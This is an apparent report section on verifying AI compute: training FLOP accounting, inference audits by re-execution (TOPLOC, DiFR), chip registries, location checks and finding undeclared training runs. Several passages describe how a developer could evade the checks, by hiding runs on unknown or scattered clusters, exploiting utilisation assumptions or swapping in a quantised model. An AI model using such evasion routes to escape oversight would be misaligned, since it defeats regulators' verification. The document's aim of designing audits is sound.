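Recording every workload takes a lot of effort, but Cankaya argues that totals would not be enough, because a model's total training FLOP and the split between training and inference are little help in checking compliance with the rules that states are likely to want. The draft's examples of such rules include running only approved models, banning certain uses, and requiring models to reason in text that people can read.

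| Rule | What a total FLOP count shows | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| No model above a compute threshold | An upper limit for the metered chips | Evidence of which operations belong to which model |
| No training at all | Nothing without the split between training and inference | Evidence of what each chip was running |
| Only approved models | Nothing | Sampled requests, repeated with the approved weights |
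| No banned uses | Nothing | The text of sampled requests |
| Reasoning in readable text | Nothing | The model's design and samples of its output |

Cankaya is clearly right about the last three rules, since two models trained with the same compute could differ on all of them. But Cankaya chose these examples, and the laws now in force start from a compute threshold, which a verifier can sometimes check using only total compute. The hypothetical cluster, running at full speed with 8-bit numbers, could perform at most 5.0 × 10^25 operations in 29 days. A verifier that knew this, and knew that the developer had used no other cluster or earlier model, could rule out a model above 10^26 FLOP without examining any workloads. The same total would not show whether a model exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

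The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists two coarse measures, the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference, among the things a verifier can check today or in the near future. This claim is about feasibility, so it is compatible with Cankaya's view that such checks are insufficient.

A LessWrong reader combined the two positions, arguing that evidence on every workload is a reasonable goal for the medium to long term but too ambitious for now. The reader suggested that verifiers begin with data that cloud companies already collect and sort the work into training, inference and "potentially training". A doubtful result would lead to an inspection and wouldn't have to prove anything by itself. The reader disclosed a small personal stake, having applied to join a research project on similar methods. The suggestion still fits the evidence on workload classifiers, which are accurate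 enough to help select workloads for inspection but make too many errors to be conclusive.

Neither coarse nor detailed records help with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Another reader pointed out that the proposal needs, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the design, considering it more a political problem than an engineering one.

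## Auditing inference as well as training

An audit of training alone would miss a large part of what AI developers do with their chips. In some training methods, the model now spends much of the time generating text, which looks like inference to an outside observer. Developers also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, and that computation never counts towards a training threshold.

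### Text generated during training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts, called rollouts. Its weights change after every round, so it has to generate new rollouts each time (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026).

In published experiments, generating rollouts takes at least half of the training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports 50% or more for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms for a model of the same size. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts use 70% of computational resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), where the model took up to 30 actions per attempt, rollouts took about 95% of the time. None of these figures describes a leading closed model.

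Text generation's share of operations can be much smaller than its share of time, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every token the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it trains on one attempt in eight, generation accounts for 73%. The EU's cumulative total appears to include the rollouts, since they contribute to the model. An auditor who counted all text generation as inference could therefore badly understate the training compute.

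### Compute spent on answers

A developer can make a model more capable after training by having it reason at length before it answers, or by having it write many attempts and picking the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US executive order ignore this. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that computes more per answer. Ansari gives these figures as an illustration, without measurements to support them.

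The hypothetical model with 110 billion parameters uses about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it instead writes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP on a single question, 20,000 times as much. Its training compute is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

Serving a popular model can also use more compute in total than training it did. The hypothetical model would reach that point after processing 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on. At an assumed 10% utilisation, its 10,000 chips could process about 390 billion tokens a day and reach that total in just under four months.

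Few public figures show how companies divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. A reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies another $2.7 billion for inference, so the split between research and inference was about 60 to 40. But the 60% isn't a training share in the legal sense, because it also covers experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took a median of about 12% of research compute at MiniMax, excluding one family of models.

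The split also depends on accounting. Cloud companies sell access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* suggests that inference will overtake training in 2027, while McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts 2030 and ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) forecasts 2033. These commercial forecasts don't all measure the same thing, but a six-year spread suggests that nobody has firm data on the present split.

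### What an inference audit can ask

An auditor may want to know whether chips were really doing inference, which model produced an answer, or whether the customer's use was allowed, and each question requires different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Does the auditor need users' text? |
|---|---|---|
| Was this chip time really inference? | Physical signals from the chips, and records of where the output went | No |
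| Did the declared model produce this output? | A signed report from protected hardware, or the means to repeat the computation | Only to repeat it, and then for a small sample |
| Was the use permitted? | The request and answer, and often the customer's identity and purpose | Yes |

### Was the chip time really inference?

A verifier can use power readings to tell training from inference quite well when the operator trains a model in the ordinary way. Using a current probe on one chip, Kimpson detected all 188 bursts of training mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The verifier can also test the monitor by running known training. A working monitor flagged all of this training, and one with a faulty reference recording flagged 0.17%, but the test doesn't expose every kind of faulty recording.

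*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects most inference chips to run a small number of popular models, so inspectors could match each workload to a known pattern. It is unclear how much a model's pattern changes when the operator uses 16 chips instead of 128. The subject of the conversation should hardly affect the pattern, because a model does much the same work answering questions about sport as about cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore study the code while the model answers harmless questions, without seeing a sensitive prompt. For the same reason, they couldn't detect a banned use from the pattern.

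Rollouts are harder to audit because generating them is inference. The chips do the same work whether the text goes to a customer or into the next round of training. An auditor would need evidence of where the text went, such as data from network taps between the chips that generate text and those that train. In the earlier hardware study, Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may no longer be a reliable boundary for regulation. One alternative is to account for all of a facility's compute, whatever its purpose.

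Billing records could help with such accounting. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock report how many tokens each request used, and that some count hidden reasoning separately. An auditor could add up these tokens, convert them into operations and compare the result with the chips' capacity. If the hypothetical service had records for only 200 billion tokens a day instead of 390 billion, the operator would have to explain what else the chips were doing. The check is loose, because utilisation varies with demand and the provider writes the records.

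### Attested inference

A trusted execution environment can sign a report on the software that will handle a request. To connect an answer with a particular model, this software must also check the hash of the weights when it loads them, then sign a record linking the request, the weights and the answer.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protected environment doesn't by itself restrict where the software sends data, so users have to review the code or rely on an auditor who has.

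Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Vertex AI and Bedrock as of 22 May 2026 and found that none offered attested inference through its API. Google and Amazon already offer the protected machines needed for it as separate products, so Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology.

Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, reasoning that it mostly repackages OpenAI's models with extra business controls. The omission matters here because Shiina and colleagues cite confidential inferencing on Azure as an existing service and mention similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ansari's finding therefore describes four interfaces in May 2026 and doesn't show that attested inference was unavailable everywhere.

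### Re-running sampled answers

An auditor who has the model's weights can also rerun a sample of its answers, and the provider needs no special hardware. The new answers often don't match the originals exactly, because servers process requests in changing groups, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the token it rated most likely.

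Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, allow for these differences by comparing numbers inside the network instead of the words. The method works as follows:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.
2. The provider compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and stores it with the answer.
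3. The auditor feeds the whole request and answer through the same model in one pass. This is much faster than writing the answer token by token.
4. The auditor compares the new numbers with the fingerprint and accepts small differences.

One test compares each number's exponent, the part that gives its order of magnitude. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. In the experiments, honest re-runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Secretly changing the model's instructions produced at least 67 differences, and using a different model produced at least 125.

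Karvonen and colleagues also check the choice of words. Many AI services choose each token by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number to it and taking the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so an auditor with the same seed can repeat the choice. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.39 for "grey" and 5.11 for "blue". The gap between the highest total and the total for the provider's token is zero if the provider chose "grey" and 0.28 if it chose "blue". Rounding causes a few small gaps, but a wrong model causes more and larger ones, so the auditor can detect it from the average gap over many tokens.

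Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. In honest re-runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. The researchers tested both versions by using them to look for quantisation, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money.

| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
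| Models tested | 8 to 70 billion parameters | 8 to 30 billion | 8 to 30 billion |
| Extra work for the provider | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token | None, if it shares the seed | Usually less data than TOPLOC |
| Main result | No false alarms or misses in the tests | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights with 2 tokens |
| Main weakness | Doesn't check how the model chose each token | Misses some very small changes when the chips differ | Doesn't check how the model chose each token |

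"Near-perfect" here means a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation, with the false-alarm rate held to 1%. Token-DiFR needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect less drastic changes. For the largest model, it reliably detected the smallest changes when both sides used the same equipment, but not when the tests combined different types of GPU.

These checks are also useful within training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose developers trained it on rollouts from computers they didn't control. They used TOPLOC to check rollouts up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them, and they withheld rewards for invalid work. The computers' owners couldn't predict which rollouts would be checked, so they had a reason to do all the work honestly.

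A lightly fine-tuned copy of an approved model is more worrying for a regulator than a quantised one, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards. Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to the weights to be much harder to detect than a different model. Neither study tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Both methods also require the weights, so an outsider can't use them on a closed model. The provider would have to supply the weights in a sealed facility, as in Cankaya's design.

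Exactly repeatable inference would remove the need for a tolerance. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual way, then replays it with a fixed order of calculation and replaces any tokens that differ. *Vosti* (2026) restricts the server to calculations that always round the same way, while still letting it process requests in groups. But two programs can each repeat their own results exactly and still produce different results from each other, as *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes. The auditor would need the provider's exact software or would have to use a tolerance.

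A matching answer identifies the model but doesn't show where the model came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. An auditor could then search the training records for the hash of the weights that produced a sampled answer. A missing hash would point to an undeclared training run.

### Seven verification mechanisms

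Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, classifies twenty ways to govern inference, of which seven concern verification.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | Evidence that approved software handled the request |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Requires R&D, about 5 to 10 years | Proof that a committed model gave the answer |
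| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires R&D | A signed link between request, weights and answer |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning steps | Deployable | Protection against later changes, which outsiders can't verify |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable, but only as descriptive reports | The company's own account of the results |
| Logs of retrieved documents and citations | Deployable | Source references without protection against tampering |
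| Readable reasoning | Deployable | Text that may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

"Deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on it. None of the four deployable mechanisms shows an outsider which model produced an answer. The three mechanisms that could are not ready, by Ansari's ratings. Zero-knowledge proofs are the furthest from practical use. One system cited by Karvonen and colleagues needs about half an hour for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The list omits re-execution, although INTELLECT-2 had already used it in 2025.

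The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five, but considered the other two, signed tool calls and readable reasoning, less ready than Ansari did. Ansari also rated each mechanism against different opponents, and judged 17 of the 20 inadequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers. The other three, including attested inference, gave only partial protection.

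### Privacy and the size of the sample

An auditor has to read what people wrote to judge whether a use was permitted. Ansari compares this level of monitoring to the surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow it. The records may also no longer exist. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out, so an auditor who decided in June to check a request from March would usually be too late.

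Storage is a smaller problem. TOPLOC fingerprints for the hypothetical service's 390 billion daily tokens would take up about 3 terabytes a day, or 1.1 petabytes a year. The provider would also have to keep the requests and answers, which are similar in size.

Sampling works very well for checking which model a provider uses. If answers average 500 tokens, the service gives about 780 million a day. If another model secretly wrote 1% of them, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, as with training segments. Repeating those 299 answers would take about as many operations as one H100 performs in a minute and a half at 40% utilisation, although the model would need the memory of several chips. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about three genuine answers would also fail, so the auditor would need a stricter test or a second check before accusing anyone.

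Detecting rare misuse requires a far larger sample. If one request in a million breaks the rules, a sample of 299 requests has a 0.03% chance of including a violation. Raising that chance to 95% requires about three million requests, which is only 0.4% of a day's total but an enormous number of private conversations for an auditor to read.

Automated review inside a TEE could reduce this intrusion. Shiina and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI that reviews requests for safety and discloses only a limited set of warning signals. Their own design, CORDE, keeps users' data inside the TEE unless the software first records exactly what it will disclose, to whom and why. Users can read these records, and a provider can't secretly delete them. On an H100, the recording added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took to finish its tasks.

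CORDE makes disclosures visible but doesn't determine whether they are justified. It relies on the TEE's hardware and on users who check their records. Automated reviewers raise false alarms, and Cankaya's inspector agents would too. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, three million conversations would produce 3,000 false alarms, and somebody might have to review them all.

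## Finding chips and training runs that were never declared

Checks on declared work can't reveal an undeclared training run. A verifier could repeat every segment of the declared run, match every sampled chatbot answer to the declared model, and find nothing wrong, even if the developer had trained a larger model on chips in another building.

### Two places to hide a run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. An undeclared run could use chips the verifier knows about, during hours the developer attributes to something else, or it could use a cluster the verifier doesn't know about. Detecting the first requires evidence of what the known chips are doing. Detecting the second requires a way to find hidden data centres, since records from known ones can't reveal them.

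A cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part. If re-execution caught 99% of false training records but the verifier had only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful cheat would use a hidden cluster and face about a 20% chance of being caught. A developer could also split a forbidden run evenly between known and hidden chips, so the study suggests setting the limit for each check at half the forbidden amount.

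Some rules need less evidence. To enforce a cap on how much computing power a state may own, the verifier has to find the chips but doesn't need to know how anyone uses them.

### Explaining every chip-hour

Compute accounting means explaining what every chip-hour was used for, so that none is left for hidden work. The verifier registers the chips, confirms where they are, and compares the hours they were active with the hours that the verified work required. It tracks chips because they are specialised and large numbers of them take up a lot of space. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms are easy to hide.

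Suppose a developer registers 100,000 H100-class chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The hypothetical run used 7.03 million, or about 10%. If the developer could explain 95% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 5% would not be enough for a second run of the same kind, but a more efficient run could fit. The theoretical minimum for reaching the EU threshold is 1.4 million chip-hours, with the chips running at full speed on 8-bit numbers. At 60% utilisation, the run would need 2.3 million, or about 3% of the month's total.

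| Fleet and period | Total chip-hours | Share used by a run like the hypothetical one | Smallest share that could reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 30 days | 72 million | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 chips, one year | 876 million | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1 million chips, 30 days | 720 million | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| 1 million chips, one year | 8.76 billion | 0.08% | 0.016% |

Small gaps add up if the developer spreads a run over several months. If 2% of chip-hours remained unexplained each month, a fleet of 100,000 chips would accumulate enough for a run like the hypothetical one in about five months. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward from month to month. A higher threshold makes the task easier because a run that crosses it needs more chip-hours. At California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the smallest share of one month's chip-hours that such a run could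 use rises from 1.9% to 19%.

Active chip-hours are fairly easy to measure, for instance with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. Converting declared work into hours is harder:

H = D / (R × U)

H is the number of chip-hours explained, D the number of operations in the declared work, R the peak number of operations per chip-hour, and U the utilisation that the verifier assumes. If the verifier assumes 50% for the hypothetical run, it can explain only 5.6 million of the 7.03 million hours, even though the developer did nothing else with the chips. If the whole fleet worked at 40%, assuming 50% would leave 20% of the month's chip-hours unexplained, enough for two hidden runs. Assuming 40% removes the false alarm, but a developer that could achieve 50% would then finish its declared work early and have the same 20% left for hidden runs.

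*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier assume a high but realistic utilisation and help honest operators reach it. The verifier could also compare the chips' power readings with the pattern expected from the declared work. Estimating operations from power alone is too imprecise here, because even the best estimator in the V100 experiment had a typical error about as large as the share of the month the verifier is trying to rule out.

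Companies need to account for non-AI computing separately. A cryptocurrency miner can prove its work from the results, but most scientific computing can't be proved this way. The study proposes moving this work to other types of chip or developing separate checks for it. It also recommends looking for declarations that don't make sense for the company, such as a major AI developer claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

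### Registering the chips

A registry records each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors check a random sample. If 10,000 of 100,000 registered chips had disappeared, an inspector who asked to see 29 chips from the registry would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A developer that spread its training run over a year would need only about 800 chips, and the inspector would have to ask for about 370 to have the same chance.

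*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* prefers this approach to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in known data centres and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. They would need permission to enter. For agreements between rivals, the registry would also have to include the output of each side's chip factories.

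Inspectors can only sample chips that are in the registry. Manufacturers had shipped millions of chips before anyone proposed a registry, and tracing all of them afterwards would be difficult. A sales record also names only the first buyer, who may pass the chips on. According to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Congress on 1 December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but he didn't say that they were Nvidia's.

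The reported smuggling deals are large enough to matter for training. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 per H100, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, which could complete the hypothetical run in three months. Smugglers probably charge more, so each deal may buy fewer chips.

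The bill in that report, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the bill had passed the Senate. A reward gives people who handle smuggled chips a reason to report them, even if the chips are not in any registry.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help confirm its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number to sign and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

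Checking a chip's location from its replies is accurate enough to show that the chip is probably in the wrong part of the world, but it can't show which building the chip is in or what it is computing. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could also answer from somewhere else. A chip that doesn't answer may be stolen, broken or switched off, and somebody has to go and look.

The US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or for monitoring the inventory. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

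That wording is broad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, or signals from the chips themselves. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published a month later set a deadline of one year after enactment. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version that a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 didn't require companies to install tracking technology. If the final rules accept certifications, part of the system will again rely on self-reporting.

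Nvidia's position has changed considerably. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes the company's earlier slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", and replies that the bill explicitly doesn't require a kill switch. In March 2026 an industry association to which Nvidia belongs called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Yet Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

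On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips and verifies their identity and location for government audits. By comparison, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

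Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that Nvidia had confirmed the tool could show which country a chip was in, but had not confirmed whether it would work against smugglers. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

Even a strict version of the Chip Security Act would provide only part of a registry for compute accounting. It covers exports, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, where a developer could also conceal a training run. It would also show where a chip was, but not how it was used.

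### Checking who rents the chips

A chip can be where the registry says it is and still be used by a developer that has declared nothing. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them. Billing records alone may not show which developer is using the chips. If cloud companies checked who really controls each large account, a regulator could add up everything that one developer rented.

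The checks could be limited to large customers, such as any account that used more than 140,000 H100-hours (about 200 chips for a month). A developer would then need at least ten accounts below that limit to reach the EU threshold, even with its chips running at full speed, and would have to connect the chips behind those accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a similar problem with exempting small users from some record-keeping, and proposes checking the identities of a sample of them to confirm that they are small.

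American policy is moving towards control of remote access, but to exclude certain customers rather than to account for everyone's training. Eastland describes a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over the rental of such clusters. Cloud companies can't apply these restrictions without knowing who their customers are.

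A cloud company also learns little about a customer's work from an identity check. A front company with genuine papers may pass the check, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to check it.

### Satellites, electricity and inspections

Large data centres are hard to conceal completely. They draw a lot of power, often have their own electrical substation, and give off heat that is visible in infrared images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still treats satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could put a data centre underground or make it look like another kind of facility. An image can give inspectors a reason to visit a site, but it can't show what is inside.

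How easily a cluster can be found depends greatly on its size. The hypothetical cluster would draw up to 14 megawatts, as some factories do, so its electricity use alone wouldn't identify it. Power plants are easy to see, but tracing their output to every user is difficult. Water use wouldn't reliably identify the cluster either. Evaporative cooling would use roughly 25,000 to 40,000 litres an hour, but the operator could choose chillers, which use more electricity and hardly any water.

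A developer could also hide a cluster inside a declared data centre. Nuclear inspectors check for secret rooms by comparing a building with its plans, including during construction. Inspectors could do the same in data centres, and suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment could tell them about orders that don't match any declared site. These sources are most useful in combination. For example, a developer that builds an unusual site to avoid satellite detection may need specialist contractors, any of whom could reveal it.

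### Groups of chips with slow outside links

Another approach is to make some known chips unsuitable for large training runs, so that the verifier has fewer chip-hours to account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow link to anything outside the group. The link would be fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the much larger tables of numbers that chips exchange during training.

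If each chip generated 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assumed, the group would send out about 1 megabyte of text per second. In ordinary training of the hypothetical model, the group would have to share its proposed changes to all 110 billion weights at every step, about 220 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers. Even if the link allowed 10 megabytes per second, sending them once would take six hours, while a step on the full cluster takes about a second. A group working alone would need more than six years to complete the hypothetical run.

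The verifier would need access to the building to install the links and make sure nobody added others, but it wouldn't have to see any code. According to the study, this is feasible with minor changes to existing technology.

The groups could still contribute to training in ways that need little communication. Rollouts for reinforcement learning are text, so they would pass through the link as easily as answers to customers. Sending in new weights after each round would take six hours, which would slow training but not prevent it. A group could also train smaller models on its own. In a month at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold for systemic risk but above the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model.

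### Training spread over distant sites

Distributed training divides one run among data centres that may be far apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects a state that breaks a training limit to use this method, because several sites of around 5,000 chips attract less attention than one large cluster. Two such sites would match the hypothetical cluster if their connection were fast enough. The verifier might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would make verification more costly and intrusive.

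| Measure | Effect of spreading the run over many sites |
|---|---|
| Chip registry | Still counts the chips, unless the rules exempt small owners |
| Location checks | Still work for each chip that answers |
| Identity checks | Work only if regulators combine records from all cloud companies |
| Satellites and electricity records | Much weaker, since twenty sites of 500 chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts each |
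| Slow outside links | Weaker if training methods need fewer exchanges between sites |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly stronger, since more sites usually involve more people |

It is uncertain how large a run scattered sites could complete in secret. INTELLECT-2 showed that developers can collect rollouts from computers they don't control, but pre-training normally requires far more communication. It would require less if separate groups of chips trained on their own and exchanged results only occasionally. With the six-hour transfer in the example above, each group could make at most about 115 exchanges in 29 days. If a method achieved good results with so few exchanges, the slow links would be a much weaker obstacle to secret training.

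*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that distributed training weakens inspections and satellite monitoring the most, while tracking chips from the factory remains useful. If a run could use thousands of consumer devices, even a perfect registry of data-centre chips would miss it. The verifier would then depend mainly on information from people involved in the project. The GPT-4 and Gemini papers list 287 and 1,254 contributors, not counting most of the staff who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could manage with fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering, but somebody would still have to install and repair the machines at every site.

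## Moving from self-reports to verified audits

A government can start verifying training compute before trusted chips or a complete registry exist, using records that developers and cloud companies already have. It can then add stronger evidence as each method matures. The order matters because an auditor can't, for example, repeat a sample of the training unless the developer has kept its checkpoints.

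| Step | Who has to act | Law or contract needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common measurement rules and retained logs | Regulator, standards body, developer | A delegated act in the EU; new rules under the state laws in California and New York |
| Independent audits of cloud and facility records | Auditor, cloud company, data-centre operator | A legal right to the records, or the developer's written consent |
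| Commitments during training | Developer, and an auditor who receives and dates the hashes | A duty or contract in force before the run begins |
| Re-execution of samples | Auditor with a trusted computing facility | Confidential access to weights and data, and agreed rules for failed checks |
| Evidence from chips or network taps | Chip manufacturers, data-centre operators, governments | Conditions of sale or purchase at home; a treaty between rivals |

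We can roughly price these steps by assuming that one chip costs $2 an hour. The hypothetical run's 7.03 million chip-hours would cost about $14 million. That is between the $7 million that Erben and colleagues cite for a run of 10^25 FLOP and the roughly $26 million implied by the $100 million budget in the zero-knowledge blueprint.

### Common rules and retained logs

The European Commission could set a calculation method in a delegated act under Article 53(5). The act would specify which peak speed to use, how to measure utilisation and how to combine the two estimates. If it required the geometric mean, the hypothetical developer would report 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Two developers with identical runs would report the same figure, although the two underlying estimates would be no more accurate.

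The developer would also have to keep its logs. Recording one reading from each of the 10,000 chips every 30 seconds produces about 840 million readings over 29 days. At 100 bytes each, they fill 84 gigabytes, so storage costs almost nothing and most of the expense is staff time. The regulator still depends on the developer's records, but it can now repeat the calculation and look for contradictions.

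Erben and colleagues lean towards having a permanent body with its own technical staff review the compute threshold, because they worry that developers would time their projects around reviews at fixed dates. Continuous review gives companies less certainty, but the same staff could also maintain the measurement rules, which need regular updating, and learn what level of utilisation is normal.

### Auditors with access to outside records

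An independent auditor could then compare the declaration with records that the developer didn't write. If the developer rents its chips, its rental contract could authorise the cloud company to release usage data to a named auditor. Without the developer's consent, a regulator needs a legal power to demand the records, and it is unclear how far the EU's powers reach. If the developer owns the data centre, the auditor needs permission to enter it and to see meter readings and purchase records. The audit would mainly take up the auditor's time, because cloud companies already collect the data for billing.

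Cloud companies could also warn the regulator during a run. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the companies add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The hypothetical cluster would use 1.4 million chip-hours, the theoretical minimum for reaching 10^25 FLOP, in just under six days. A regulator that had received no notification by then would have more than three weeks to ask why.

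The bill rules out a model above California's threshold but not one above the EU's. Readings from the chips' own counters would be more precise, but with an error of 2 percentage points in utilisation, the 16-bit total would be between 9.4 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, a range that still includes the EU threshold.

An audit of bills and meters also gives fairly weak protection against deception. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues' scale of four assurance levels for AI audits. At the highest level, auditors inspect facilities at short notice, take sampled hardware apart and monitor continuously for signs of deceit. Brundage and colleagues think the highest levels are not yet feasible.

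### Commitments while the run is in progress

The next step is to have the developer commit to its account of the run before anyone chooses what to check. In the blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor signs the last hash in the developer's chain of commitments at the end of the run, and only then reveals the random number that selects the samples. The developer therefore learns which parts the auditor will examine too late to rewrite them.

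Simpler commitments would be enough for re-execution. If the developer divides the hypothetical run into 10,000 segments, the hashes of its checkpoints take up about 320 kilobytes, and the checkpoints themselves take up 13 petabytes. Storing the checkpoints would cost about €230,000, or less than 2% of the cost of the run, at the price per petabyte that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for hard drives.

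The commitments show that the developer settled in time on its account of 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, but not that the account is true. The EU notification would be a convenient place for the first hash, because the Commission already expects providers to file the notification before the large pre-training run.

### Repeating samples of the run

With the checkpoints in place, an auditor could repeat 299 of the 10,000 segments using about 3% of the original compute, or $420,000 at the assumed price. Making the training exactly repeatable could cost more, because the slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured would add $0.2 million to $1.2 million to the cost of the run.

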